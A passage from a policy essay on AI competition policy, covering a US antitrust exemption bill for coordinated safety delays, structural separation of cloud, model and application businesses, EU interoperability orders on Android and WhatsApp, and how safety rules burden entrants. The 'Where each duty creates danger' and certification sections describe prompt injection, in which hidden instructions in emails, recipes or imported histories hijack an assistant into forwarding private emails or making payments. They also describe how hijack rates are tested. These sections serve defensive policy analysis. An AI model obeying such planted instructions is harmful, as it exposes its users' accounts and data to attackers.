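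The bans on dividing markets and on boycotts apply only to the information clause, though Schiff's one-page summary suggests they apply to everything. An agreement on prices would almost certainly fail the exclusive-purpose test, but other abuses are easier to disguise. Two developers might divide the market by agreeing that one won't supply biology laboratories and the other won't supply security firms, with each citing a genuine hazard. Extending the bans to the delay clause would remove most of this danger, though they would need an exception for refusing to serve people who pose one of the listed risks.

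Secrecy makes such abuses harder to discover, and customers cannot challenge a delay they don't know about. The department could publish the companies' names and the length of the delay but withhold the technical details, since a description of an unrepaired flaw should stay secret. The bill also gives no role to the government's own AI testers, although the antitrust lawyers who receive the notice will rarely be able to judge whether a delay makes an attack less likely.

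### Faults that would leave the protection unused

Companies rarely do anything for a single purpose. A developer that delays a dangerous model also protects its reputation, and perhaps its share price. Under the exclusive-purpose test, a cautious lawyer would worry about every email that mentions either, especially since a company that fails the test faces triple damages, as it would without the Act. Congress could limit damages to actual losses for companies that filed an honest notice, as it already does for joint research.

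If Congress also relaxed the purpose test, it would need the necessity requirement even more. Relying less on purpose and more on necessity would be a good trade, because a judge can compare the length of a delay with the time needed to repair a flaw more easily than determine a manager's motives.

The bill handles distillation, its sponsors' main example, awkwardly. The information clause would cover a warning about a suspicious account, but not an agreement to block the account if a court treated that agreement as a boycott. The companies could rely on the delay clause instead, since blocking an account limits the use of AI, but they would have to notify the department before acting. Congress could solve this by making clear that one standing notice covering all accounts linked to the four countries is enough.

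Officials could give companies more certainty by approving agreements in advance, as they do under the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act protects agreements between companies for national defence, but only after the Attorney General has found that the companies could not reasonably achieve the same purpose with less harm to competition. That process would be too slow for a newly discovered fault. A shorter version might let companies begin a delay at once and give the Justice Department ten days to object. After that, the companies would be safe from damages as long as they kept to what they had described.

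Latta had proposed a stricter version in June 2026, in an amendment to a larger House bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have required companies to notify the FTC as well, and would have ended their protection if either agency determined that they were acting in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". This would have done more to prevent cartels, but companies could have lost their protection because an official changed their mind. The July bill leaves the decision to a judge.

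### For and against an exemption

The bill has unusually varied supporters. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), published by Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists supporters including Google, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative America First Policy Institute. Google is the only leading model developer on the list. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), published by Senator Jim Banks's office, adds scholars at other conservative institutes and Slater, who spoke for the Justice Department on AI competition in 2025 and now works at the think tank American Compass. Slater considers the exemption "well crafted" to minimise the risks of rivals sharing information.

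The Law Reform Institute, headed by Tim Schnabel, developed a statutory proposal in 2025 and advised the bill's sponsors. The institute argues in Just Security that guidance would be a good first step but, unlike a statute, would leave companies exposed to private plaintiffs and claims under state law. It also argues that small developers need the protection most, because they can least afford a long legal review before each conversation.

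Most of the antitrust experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel disagreed in November. The most common answer was that agreements to slow the release of new capabilities need no exemption but that guidance would help. One expert pointed out that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. But that flexibility has a disadvantage. In December 2024, companies that had relied on the old guidelines for 24 years suddenly had none.

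The panel's answer is most convincing for delays, the subject of the Chamber's question. It is less relevant to sharing warnings about distillation, where the harm to competition is usually small and the 2015 Act has shown that a statute can work. Congress could pass the information clause now and take longer over the other clause.

Ferguson's doubts about companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption were a personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying such companies want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". On the same day, Republican senators Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley rejected an exemption outright. "Absolutely not," said Hawley, who objected to letting "three or four" of the most powerful companies in history collude, according to a Politico report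 reposted in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026).

These critics were responding to the call for a coordinated slowdown, and so was the administration when it made its "moat-digging" charge in October. Law360 reported that by then AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. The July bill is narrower because it requires a listed risk, a notice and proof of purpose. But three or four companies could use its delay clause to slow down together, so the criticism still partly applies.

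OpenAI said in September that it needed no waiver for its safety work with rivals, which gives some support to Hanley and Rao's charge that the companies' request is a ruse. If no waiver is needed for that work, an exemption would mainly add freedom to agree on delays, which a cartel would also want. But the Frontier Model Forum's members had been cautious enough to avoid even discussing how to counter distillation. This caution is consistent with OpenAI's remark if the companies feel safe sharing tests but not acting jointly against users.

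Supporters of an exemption have also tried to attach one to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow version in the bill earlier in the year. The House and Senate must still agree on the same text before any exemption in the bill becomes law. On 29 September, when the AI executives visited the White House, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" on AI but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

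There is no public sign that either chamber has voted on the July bill itself. If both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

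## Separating cloud, model and application businesses

Unlike an antitrust exemption, which changes what rival developers may do together, structural separation bars a single company from owning businesses at two levels of an industry. It could let many more firms compete to build AI products without adding a frontier developer, so an advocate of concentration-based governance might support it too. But it could also cut developers off from money and security staff, and American courts have recently rejected three attempts to break up large technology companies.

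### From ownership bans to equal treatment

The strictest form of separation is a ban on ownership. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred American railways from carrying most goods in which they had an interest, so that a railway could not favour its own coal over a rival mine's. In 1909 the Supreme Court weakened the ban by holding that a railway could carry coal from a company in which it owned shares. A similar ban for AI would have to cover minority stakes expressly, because many links between cloud companies and developers take this form.

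Functional separation lets one owner keep both businesses but gives each its own managers, staff and accounts. In 2005 BT, Britain's former telephone monopoly, agreed to put its local network into a division called Openreach, which had to serve BT and its rivals on the same terms. The regulator later decided Openreach was not independent enough, and in 2017 BT agreed to make it a legally separate company, though BT still owns it.

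A non-discrimination duty is milder still. It lets a company run both businesses as it likes, provided the company treats outside customers as well as it treats itself. Regulators have often enforced such duties by making companies publish their prices and charge everyone the same.

Charging every developer the same price for computing may not protect rivals, though. Suppose a cloud company spends $60 on the computing for a task and charges every model developer $100 for it, including its own model division. Each developer has another $20 of costs, and customers pay $110. An outside developer loses $10 on every task. The model division's accounts show the same loss, but the group as a whole makes $30. It would have made $40 by selling the computing to an outsider, so this strategy makes sense only if the group expects rivals to give up. Separate accounts would help a regulator notice the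 loss, and an ownership ban would remove the motive for it.

### Who owns which layer

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. When someone asked ChatGPT for a joke in 2024, the application used OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese company TSMC.

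In May 2024, few companies were strong in several layers. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) mapped the industry that month and placed Alphabet at the frontier in chip design, cloud and models, but Amazon only in cloud and Anthropic only in models. Most of the large companies now have some business in at least three layers.

| Company | Chips | Cloud | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
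| Google | Designs its own | Sells to others | Gemini | Search, Gmail, Gemini app |
| Amazon | Designs its own | Sells to others | Nova, and a stake in Anthropic | Alexa, shopping |
| Microsoft | Designs its own | Sells to others | Its own models, and a stake in OpenAI | Office, Copilot |
| Nvidia | Leading designer | Invests in cloud companies | Publishes open-weight models | Few |
| Meta | Designs some for itself | Mainly for itself | Muse | Facebook, WhatsApp |
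| OpenAI | Designing its own with Broadcom | Mostly rents | GPT | ChatGPT, Codex |
| Anthropic | Buys or rents | Mostly rents | Claude | Claude app, Claude Code |

### Where the proposals would cut

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, made the general case for separation in a 2019 article, *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*. A company that runs a platform and also sells its own goods there competes with businesses that depend on it, and can use its position to put them at a disadvantage. Khan was writing about online platforms, but a cloud company that trains models has the same conflict of interest. A 2021 bill in Congress, the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, would have barred the largest platforms from owning businesses that created such a conflict, but it did not pass.

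Narechania and Sitaraman apply this reasoning to AI. They mainly propose separating cloud computing from models and applications, so that cloud companies sell computing to any customer, much as a utility sells electricity. They would let chips and cloud stay together if regulators found that this improved the service. They prefer separation to a non-discrimination duty alone because it is easier to enforce, since a regulator only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business. They would still add equal-access duties, because a cloud company with no models of its own could overcharge some developers or turn them away.

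They do not expect open-weight models to solve the problem, because a company that controls the cloud can profit from other people's free software. In 2019, for example, Amazon released its own database service based on MongoDB, an open-source product. DeepSeek's later success at low cost, which Sitaraman discussed in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, complicates their account of the model layer. It affects their argument about the cloud less, because even a cheap model has to run somewhere.

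Vipra and Korinek, who expected the frontier to move towards monopoly, want to stop the leading developers from extending their power into the industries that use their models, so that competition there can keep prices down and improve service. For example, a developer that also sold legal software could give its own product each new model three months early, and other firms' legal software might then fail even if it was better. If regulators prevented this, the industry might have a few firms at the frontier and many building on their models. That is about as close as competition policy comes to concentration-based governance.

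The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, has a broader programme. In *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, von Thun and Hanley (2024) call on governments to break up concentrations of power in every layer, make dominant firms supply computing power without discrimination, separate businesses "where necessary", and annul exclusive partnerships that unfairly limit competition. Unlike Vipra and Korinek, they also want more variety among model developers, so their programme, if it succeeded, might increase the number of companies that a safety authority has to inspect. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* adds the options of keeping model developers out of related markets and stopping chip designers from investing in developers.

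### What courts have done when asked for a break-up

The government asked Judge Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, which uses Google's search engine by default and accounts for 20% of American searches. He refused in September 2025. In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), he found that the government had not shown that milder remedies would fail, or that enough of Google's dominance came from its illegal contracts, rather than its good products, to justify a sale. More than 80% of Chrome's users were outside the United States, although the case concerned only the American market. The government's economist expected the sale to shift only about 7% of the market to rivals. Mehta also rejected a proposed order that would have made Google sell its Android operating system if competition had not improved after five years.

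Both sides appealed. The Justice Department and several states gave notice in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026), but they are not asking for Google to be made to sell Chrome. Their cross-appeal, set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), concerns Mehta's refusal to ban Google's payments to the companies that distribute its search engine. The American Economic Liberties Project, an outside group, does want Mehta to reconsider the sale, according to its *Amicus Brief*. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the government and Google asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December.

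A second judge, Leonie Brinkema, refused in September 2026 to split up Google's advertising technology. The Justice Department had warned that Google could otherwise manipulate its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect", while Google stressed that the advertising exchange handled 55 million requests a second, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). The department had also argued that the Chrome ruling should not count against it, because Chrome was neither a monopoly nor part of the illegal conduct. Brinkema nevertheless found a sale "neither realistic nor needed", quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. The department has not ruled out an appeal.

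The FTC's case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp failed because the judge found that Meta had no monopoly, so he never had to choose a remedy. The FTC has appealed. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* put the two agencies' record at 0–3, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come. After the Chrome ruling, ITIF's *Breakdown Not Breakup* (2025) predicted that break-ups were unlikely in the ad tech and Meta cases, and so far neither case has led to one.

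These cases show how hard it is to win a break-up in an American court, which can order one only to remedy a proven violation. They are weaker evidence on whether separation would be good policy. Congress can separate businesses that have broken no law, as it did with the railways. British authorities can too, after investigating a market, and in 2009 they ordered the airport company BAA to sell Gatwick, Stansted and a Scottish airport.

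### A cloud company with no model of its own

A cloud company can see when a customer starts a very large training run, and it can cut off the customer's computing power. If it also develops models, it is poorly placed to police its customers. They may suspect it of using safety checks to learn their plans, and it may be reluctant to demand precautions that its own model division does not take. Aguirre suggests that splitting up businesses, as governments have done with electricity and railways, may help when a third party has to report on AI developers.

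Reports from a cloud company that owned no models would be more credible, but the company would still need customers. If one developer provided $10 billion of its yearly revenue, its managers might hesitate to report that developer, much as New York's emissions inspectors were lenient when a car owner could go elsewhere. Separation therefore has to come with a legal duty to report that applies to every cloud company, so that customers can't switch to a more lenient one. A government could impose that duty without separation, so separation would mainly make the reports more trustworthy.

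Equal-access rules can get in the way of such checks. If a cloud company must serve every customer, a developer with weak security could insist on buying the computing power for a frontier model. The law would need an exception for customers that failed published security tests. Preferably, an outside body would decide who had failed, because a cloud company could abuse the exception.

### Money, security staff and the pressure to sell

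Von Thun and Hanley themselves wrote in 2024 that an independent start-up could hardly survive without an outside sponsor, often a cloud company. But the leading developers can now raise money elsewhere, as Anthropic did with its share sale in November 2026. A ban on cloud investment would therefore hurt newcomers most and would tend to keep the number of frontier developers low, which its supporters did not intend.

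The Chrome ruling suggests how a separation could affect security. Chrome relied on Google's engineers and systems for sign-in, cybersecurity and warnings about dangerous websites. A Google executive testified that a separate Chrome would be "a shadow" of the current product and less secure. The executive had an obvious interest in saying so, but Mehta was also highly skeptical that anyone could sell Chrome without damaging it. Google's AI laboratory probably depends on the parent company at least as much, because its models run on Google's chips in Google's data centres. Anthropic manages without its own cloud business, but it has to trust several other companies to protect the computers that hold its models. A separation would also split security staff who had worked together among different employers.

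A developer that stands alone may also have to sell its models sooner. Google can pay for a six-month delay out of its advertising revenue, while an independent laboratory that lost its parent's money might run short. But a rich parent can also fund a race. A large group also has more to lose from a disaster, which should make it more careful if Keeley's argument about banks applies here. These effects are too uncertain to settle whether to order a split, but a government that did so could reduce the pressure to sell early by making the parent leave the laboratory with enough cash for several years.

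### Comparing two designs

One form of separation would bar cloud providers from owning or investing in model developers. The other would bar frontier model developers from selling applications.

| | Cloud split from models | Models split from applications |
|---|---|---|
| Companies most affected | Google, Amazon, Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta |
| Entry | Fairer access to computing, but less money for new developers | Much easier for application makers |
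| Frontier developers | Could rise or fall by one or two | Probably unchanged at first |
| Oversight | Cloud companies become more credible monitors | Developers see less of what users do |
| Main cost | Lost investment and shared security | Lost revenue and an unclear boundary |

How the cloud split affects the number of developers depends on what happens to the divested businesses. If Google spun off its laboratory, the number would stay the same. Microsoft's model division might become a new independent rival, or a buyer might close it and hire the staff.

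Splitting models from applications would do most to prevent the favouritism Vipra and Korinek fear, since no developer would have its own legal or medical software to favour. It might also improve safety through customer choice, because a company that builds products on other firms' models can test those models far better than an ordinary user can. But a developer that runs its own chatbot can notice that someone has spent weeks asking about pathogens, and close the account. If it sold only to a hundred application makers, each would see only part of a user's activity, and the developer might see none of it unless its contracts required them to pass on warnings.

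The boundary between models and applications would also be very hard to draw. A chatbot is little more than a model with a text box and some instructions, and a coding agent adds only slightly more. OpenAI would have to give up ChatGPT, its main source of revenue, while a competitor abroad kept both businesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) notes that separation may be easier to administer than neutrality rules but is more likely to prohibit harmless conduct. Here, separation might not even be easier to administer. The boundary between cloud and models is clearer, as long as the law lets developers build data centres for their own use and restricts only those that rent computing to others.

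Either split could also raise prices if both separated businesses had market power. Suppose an AI service costs nothing to run, and customers would buy 100 million tasks if they were free and one million fewer for each dollar added to the price per task. A company that owned the only cloud and the only model would charge $50 and sell 50 million tasks. If two companies owned them, the cloud company would charge the developer $50, the developer would charge customers $75, and sales would halve. Economists call this double marginalisation. It disappears if several equally good developers compete, because none can add a markup, and the price returns to $50. Separation therefore raises prices least where the model layer is already competitive.

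Functional separation of the cloud business, combined with a duty to report large training runs, would probably secure most of the safety benefit while leaving investment in place. The cloud division would keep customers' plans from the model division but could still warn the government and share its security staff. Openreach's history suggests that a regulator would have to monitor the separation for years. For applications, requiring developers to give outside firms each new model on the same day and on the same terms as their own products would address much of the problem, without requiring anyone to define the boundary between a model and a chatbot.

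## Requiring interoperability and access

An access duty requires a company to open something it controls to other firms, but doesn't break the company up. In AI, what it must open may be a phone's functions, a user's own history, data gathered from millions of users, or a model and the computers that run it.

| Duty | Effect on switching | Effect on entry | Main safety concern |
|---|---|---|---|
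| Interoperability: rival assistants can use a phone's or platform's functions | Easier, because the rival can do as much on the same phone | Helps assistant makers, even those that rent their model | More programs can act on a user's accounts |
| Portability: users can move their data and history | Much easier for long-standing users | Helps newcomers win users from a leader | Theft of exported histories, and switching to avoid refusals |
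| Data sharing: competitors receive data from a company's users | Little direct effect | Helps where quality depends on past use | Exposure of individuals |
| Access to models or computing | Little direct effect | Helps application makers, and perhaps new frontier developers | Copying |

Only access to computing directly helps a company train a frontier model. The other duties mostly help firms build products on existing models, so they won't necessarily increase the number of frontier developers.

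Portability can make switching assistants worthwhile. Suppose a rival assistant would be worth $3 a month more to a user, but teaching it their habits would take time they value at $40. The user would need just over 13 months to make up for that time, and both assistants might be obsolete by then. If the user could move their history and spend only $10 worth of time on teaching, they would need under four months.

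European data protection law already lets people take the personal data they have provided to a company and, where technically feasible, have it sent to another. Regulators have read this right as excluding what the company inferred about them. A user could therefore take a message saying they are vegetarian, but perhaps not the assistant's conclusion that they shop late and forget appointments. Losing such conclusions is one reason switching assistants is hard.

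### The European orders on Google

Two decisions of 16 July 2026 under the EU's Digital Markets Act contain the most ambitious access duties for AI. The decisions specify how Google must meet duties it already had, so they are binding but carry no fine, as the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains.

In its *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), the European Commission required Google to give rivals access to 11 features of Android, which about 60% of European mobile users have on their phones. Rival assistants will be able to respond to a spoken wake word, read what is on the screen and carry out tasks in other apps, such as ordering a meal. Many of these abilities are now almost exclusive to Google's Gemini. Google must provide the features free of charge by 1 August 2027, but has an extra year to let several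 assistants listen for their own wake words at once. Rivals will also get equal access to the small models that Google installs on phones, which is a limited form of model access.

Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, supports using regulation to require equal access because antitrust cases can take a decade to produce remedies. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, objected to the draft measures, arguing that they would weaken incentives to innovate on Android and treat Google as a public utility. This objection has some merit, because Google must also share each new function of these features as soon as its own services can use it. But Google would benefit from selling a better assistant, and phone makers may still choose which one to install as the default.

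The other decision concerns search data. A chatbot that answers questions about current events usually searches the web first, a step called grounding. According to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries* (2026), the Commission found that Google's chatbots do this better than ChatGPT or Claude because of what Google has learned from its search users. Google argued that chatbots were not search engines and should get no data. The Commission replied that the search component of a chatbot crawls, indexes and ranks pages as other search engines do.

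Google's earlier offer had attracted one licensee. Under that offer, Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed the same text in the previous 13 months, which removed 90% to 100% of unique queries. Rare queries are the most useful to a small search engine because it seldom sees them, but they are the most likely to identify someone.

Under the new rules, Google must remove names, passwords and other rare terms, and place each user in a group of at least 1,000 with the same location, device type and language. An unusual question made of common words, such as whether leek and walnut soup can be frozen twice, would therefore have a better chance of reaching rivals. A question whose common words describe one person might too. Google said its security team needed less than two hours to link queries to named users under the draft rules. That is a serious warning, but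 Google wanted to withhold the data, and the Commission later revised the rules.

The European Commission also relies on contracts. Under its *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026) on search data, recipients must keep the data apart from other datasets, may not train general-purpose models on it, and must pass an independent audit before receiving it. They must also have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. A company less than two years old needs more than €50 million in investment, while an older one must have run a search service in the EU for two years. A three-year-old company that launched its search service last year would apparently meet neither test. These conditions keep out careless recipients, but also some of the newcomers the duty should help.

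Sharing is due to start in January 2027. In September 2026 Google challenged both decisions at the EU's General Court, arguing that they would weaken privacy and create security risks (Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*). Google also says Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). An appeal does not by itself suspend the decisions.

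### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

On 9 June 2026, the European Commission issued an interim order for the EU requiring Meta to restore rival chatbots' access to WhatsApp. Italy had already issued an interim order against the WhatsApp terms that shut them out. The Commission acted under ordinary antitrust law instead of the Digital Markets Act. Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that the order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029.

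Meta had offered to let rivals back in for a fee, which Ribera called too high for them to sustain. Meta said it would appeal, and complained that OpenAI and other huge companies would get free use of a service that many European businesses pay for. Meta's complaint about who benefits is fair, but a fee that is unaffordable only for its AI competitors can exclude them as effectively as a ban.

The Commission's full decision, published in October, rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the exclusion, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. If a platform is short of capacity, it can cap the messages each chatbot sends, including its own.

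This duty is much less dangerous than the Android one. A chatbot on WhatsApp receives the messages a user sends it, while an assistant with control of the phone could open the user's bank app.

### The American and British versions

Judge Mehta's order in the Google search case requires Google to give qualified competitors a single copy of part of its search index, along with continuing data on what users search for and click. The National Taxpayers Union's *Google Antitrust Ruling* points out that the continuing data carries more privacy risk because it is harder to anonymise and Google has to share it repeatedly.

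Google must also supply rivals with search results and search advertisements for five years while they build their own systems. Rivals may not use this material to train large language models, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*. A technical committee advises on privacy and on which competitors qualify. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* (2026) reports that the order also includes a six-year ban on exclusive distribution contracts for the Gemini app.

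In May 2026 Mehta refused to pause the sharing during Google's appeal, because the sharing was still months away and nobody could yet say what harm it might do. MLex reported that the Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a pause. By October Google was complaining that officials wanted measures beyond the order (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). The appeals are still pending. A remedy for conduct the government challenged in 2020 may therefore reach rivals only after chatbots have changed the market again.

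In Britain, the CMA's conduct requirements apply only to the activity for which a company has strategic market status. Google's status in search covers the AI answers on its results pages but did not originally cover the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the CMA proposed requirements on fair ranking, choice screens, publishers' control over the use of their content, and the portability of search data. For phones, the CMA first sought commitments, and in February Apple offered developers a clearer process for requesting access to iPhone features. This is softer than the Commission's list of 11 features and deadlines.

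### Where each duty creates danger

An assistant that acts for its user can follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or web page, which is known as prompt injection. If the assistant can read messages and make payments, the attacker may be able to do both. If each assistant on a phone had a 1% chance a year of being hijacked this way, a user who replaced Gemini with a rival would still face a 1% risk, but one who gave full access to three assistants would face about 3%. The danger of interoperability therefore depends on whether users replace their assistant or add more, and the Android decision allows both. However, if everyone used Gemini, one flaw could expose every Android phone in Europe.

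Portability creates different risks. Someone who breaks into an account might export years of private conversations at once, and an imported history could contain hidden instructions for the new assistant. Developers can reduce these risks by asking users to confirm their identity before an export, waiting a day before sending the file, and having the new assistant use an imported history as information without following any instructions in it.

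Easier switching also lets users look for the assistant that refuses least, as New York drivers looked for lenient emissions inspectors. This matters less when criminals want help with weapons, because those using throwaway accounts have no history to lose and can already switch. It matters more when someone has become attached to a chatbot and wants a less cautious one that remembers them. But portability also helps users leave a chatbot that has encouraged self-harm, if they recognise the problem. A minimum safety rule for all chatbots would address the risk better than making it harder for everyone to switch.

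Access to models carries the greatest risk of copying. A competitor with a legal right to buy access could collect 16 million exchanges for $160,000, at one cent each. That is about as many as Chinese laboratories took from Anthropic's models. A contract could forbid distillation, but the developer would have to detect and prove it before cutting off the customer. The duty to provide access should therefore let developers limit unusual volumes and suspend a suspected copier while an outside body examines the evidence.

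A right to access every new model on release day could also conflict with a cautious launch, in which a developer first gives a dangerous model to a few trusted users. The rule could allow such a launch if the developer kept the model out of its own applications for as long as access was restricted. That condition would discourage the developer from inventing a danger to gain a head start.

### When security becomes an excuse

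The Digital Markets Act allows Google to take only "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of its system, and Google has to justify them. For five of the 11 Android features, the Commission lets Google go further and admit only certified assistants. The five cover stored app data, suggestions based on the user's situation, and three ways of acting on apps or the phone itself. Google and independent third parties will issue the certificates.

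Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that this returns control to Google, which approves the independent certifiers, can revoke certificates and chooses who hears appeals. Some conditions are also vague. For example, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is harder for an official to check than whether a software connection works. In an earlier decision on Apple, the Commission said that a company could not exclude others merely because it did not trust them.

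The Commission was probably right to treat assistants more strictly than the headphones and watches that connect to an iPhone, since a hijacked assistant can do far more damage. The weakness is in who makes that judgment. The draft Android measures also had few exact speed requirements, whereas the earlier Apple decision set them for one wireless feature, according to Wolters Kluwer's *All for One and One for None*. Without such requirements, Google could grant rivals access but still give them a slower connection.

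Logs would help with both problems. A log records which assistant read which data, what it did and whether the user approved. After an attack, investigators could use the log to find out what went wrong and who was affected. Officials could also compare how long the phone took to carry out the same request from Gemini and from a rival. But logs contain private details and would show Google how people use its competitors. They should be encrypted, kept on the phone for a limited time, and released only with the user's consent or under a legal order.

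### A rival asks for Gemini's permissions

Suppose a small European company makes an assistant that runs on a rented model. The company wants users to be able to say "order my usual shopping and tell my partner when it will arrive". To do this as well as Gemini, the assistant must detect its wake word, read the shopping list, operate the supermarket's app in the background and send a message.

The company needs a certificate to operate the supermarket's app and to send messages through another app. It does not need one to use the wake word, run in the background, or receive live data from the microphone, camera and screen. The exemption for live data is surprising, because an assistant that could only listen and watch could still do great harm. The main protection for that data is the user's consent, on the same terms that apply to Google.

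It applies on 3 May 2027, two days after Google has to start accepting applications, and Google must answer within four weeks. In tests with 500 messages that contain hidden instructions, the assistant obeys the instructions in 10. Google refuses the certificate.

Whether the refusal is fair depends on how Gemini does in the same tests. If Gemini obeyed nine, the difference could easily be chance, and Google would be using security to exclude an assistant no worse than its own. If Gemini obeyed one, and Google had published a limit of five before anyone applied, the refusal would be reasonable. Even then, Google should have to tell the company which attacks succeeded, in enough detail for it to fix the weaknesses, and retest the assistant promptly. An outside tester should choose new attacks each time, since Gemini's engineers may have prepared it for the old ones.

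Google could also offer a narrower permission. The assistant might fill the shopping basket and draft the message but need the user's approval before paying or sending. The decision forbids unnecessary friction for rivals, so Google would have to show that the test results justified the approval step, or require it for Gemini too.

Suppose the assistant passes on its second attempt, and in October a researcher finds that text hidden in a recipe can make the assistant forward private emails. Google may temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users serious and immediate harm. It could block the assistant's access to email that day and leave the wake word working. The suspension should lapse unless an independent certifier confirms the flaw within a few days. The certifier should also ask what Google did the last time Gemini had a similar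 flaw. If Google repaired Gemini without switching it off, it would need a good reason to keep a rival assistant switched off for a month.

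## Writing safety rules that leave room for entrants

Safety laws could make it harder for new AI developers to enter the market. If developers must file reports, pay auditors or win approval before releasing a model, established firms can usually meet these requirements more easily than newcomers. A small company that needs a certificate before its assistant can send messages on Android faces a minor version of this problem. Two rules that demand the same level of safety may have very different effects on entry, depending on how developers must comply.

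### How a safety rule keeps newcomers out

The simplest barrier to entry is a fixed cost. Compliance that costs $20 million a year would take 0.04% of revenue at a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, but 20% at one with $100 million.

The $20 million is only an illustration, and published estimates for actual laws are scarce. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute used several AI models to estimate how much work an early version of New York's RAISE Act would require. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. At $200 an hour, the highest comes to $562,000, or about 0.6% of $100 million. The method was rough, and a law that required government testing before each release would cost more.

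Audits cost small companies a larger share of their revenue than they cost large ones. After Congress tightened accounting rules in 2002, the Government Accountability Office found that listed companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth more than $1 billion.

A new frontier developer gets most of its money from investors, so its revenue is a poor guide to what it can afford. The middle tier of the FRONTIER Act starts at $1 billion of AI spending over three years, or about $333 million a year. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would add 6% to that, which would rarely be enough on its own to keep a company out of the market.

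Delay can cost a newcomer much more than an established developer. If a start-up spends $25 million a month and has nothing to sell until an agency approves its first model, a 90-day review costs it $75 million. An established developer in the same queue still earns money from its previous model.

Licences also give officials a reason to turn entrants away, since they will get the blame if they approve a dangerous model, but few people will notice if a good laboratory never opens. Frazier compares this with drug approval, and claims that long trials and reviews have made "upstart drug developers" an oxymoron. That is an exaggeration, because small biotechnology companies invent many new drugs, but they often sell them to large companies that can afford the final trials. An AI start-up might likewise sell itself to a developer that already knows how to win approval.

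Finally, the largest firms may shape the standard. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observed that legislators increasingly build developers' own safety frameworks into reporting duties. These duties are easy for a newcomer to meet if it can write its own framework, but much harder if the regulator comes to expect every committee and procedure that the leaders have. The EU's code of practice came from a process that included independent experts, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Even so, the code lets a developer do less testing if its new model is about as safe as a suitable earlier model that the developer knows well, and established developers have more such models.

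A rule can also help large firms by making customers nervous. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites when Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites' use of outside technology suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%, and concentration among those suppliers rose by 17% because sites were more likely to keep the biggest ones. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year.

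### What current laws require

| Law | Every developer it covers | Larger developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A public report with each new model; reports of serious incidents | A published safety framework; summaries of risks from internal use; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU code of practice (voluntary, for models with systemic risk) | A safety framework; a report on each model; outside evaluation in many cases; incident reports | The same duties, but smaller companies may comply in simpler ways |
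| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours | Middle tier: a safety framework, a yearly independent audit and registration. Top tier: also continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

These duties are mostly about disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded SB 53, recommended "trust but verify". Both American texts place the heaviest duties on the richest developers, the opposite of what a company trying to keep others out would want. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend models could matter far more to a newcomer than the paperwork.

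### Choosing who has to comply

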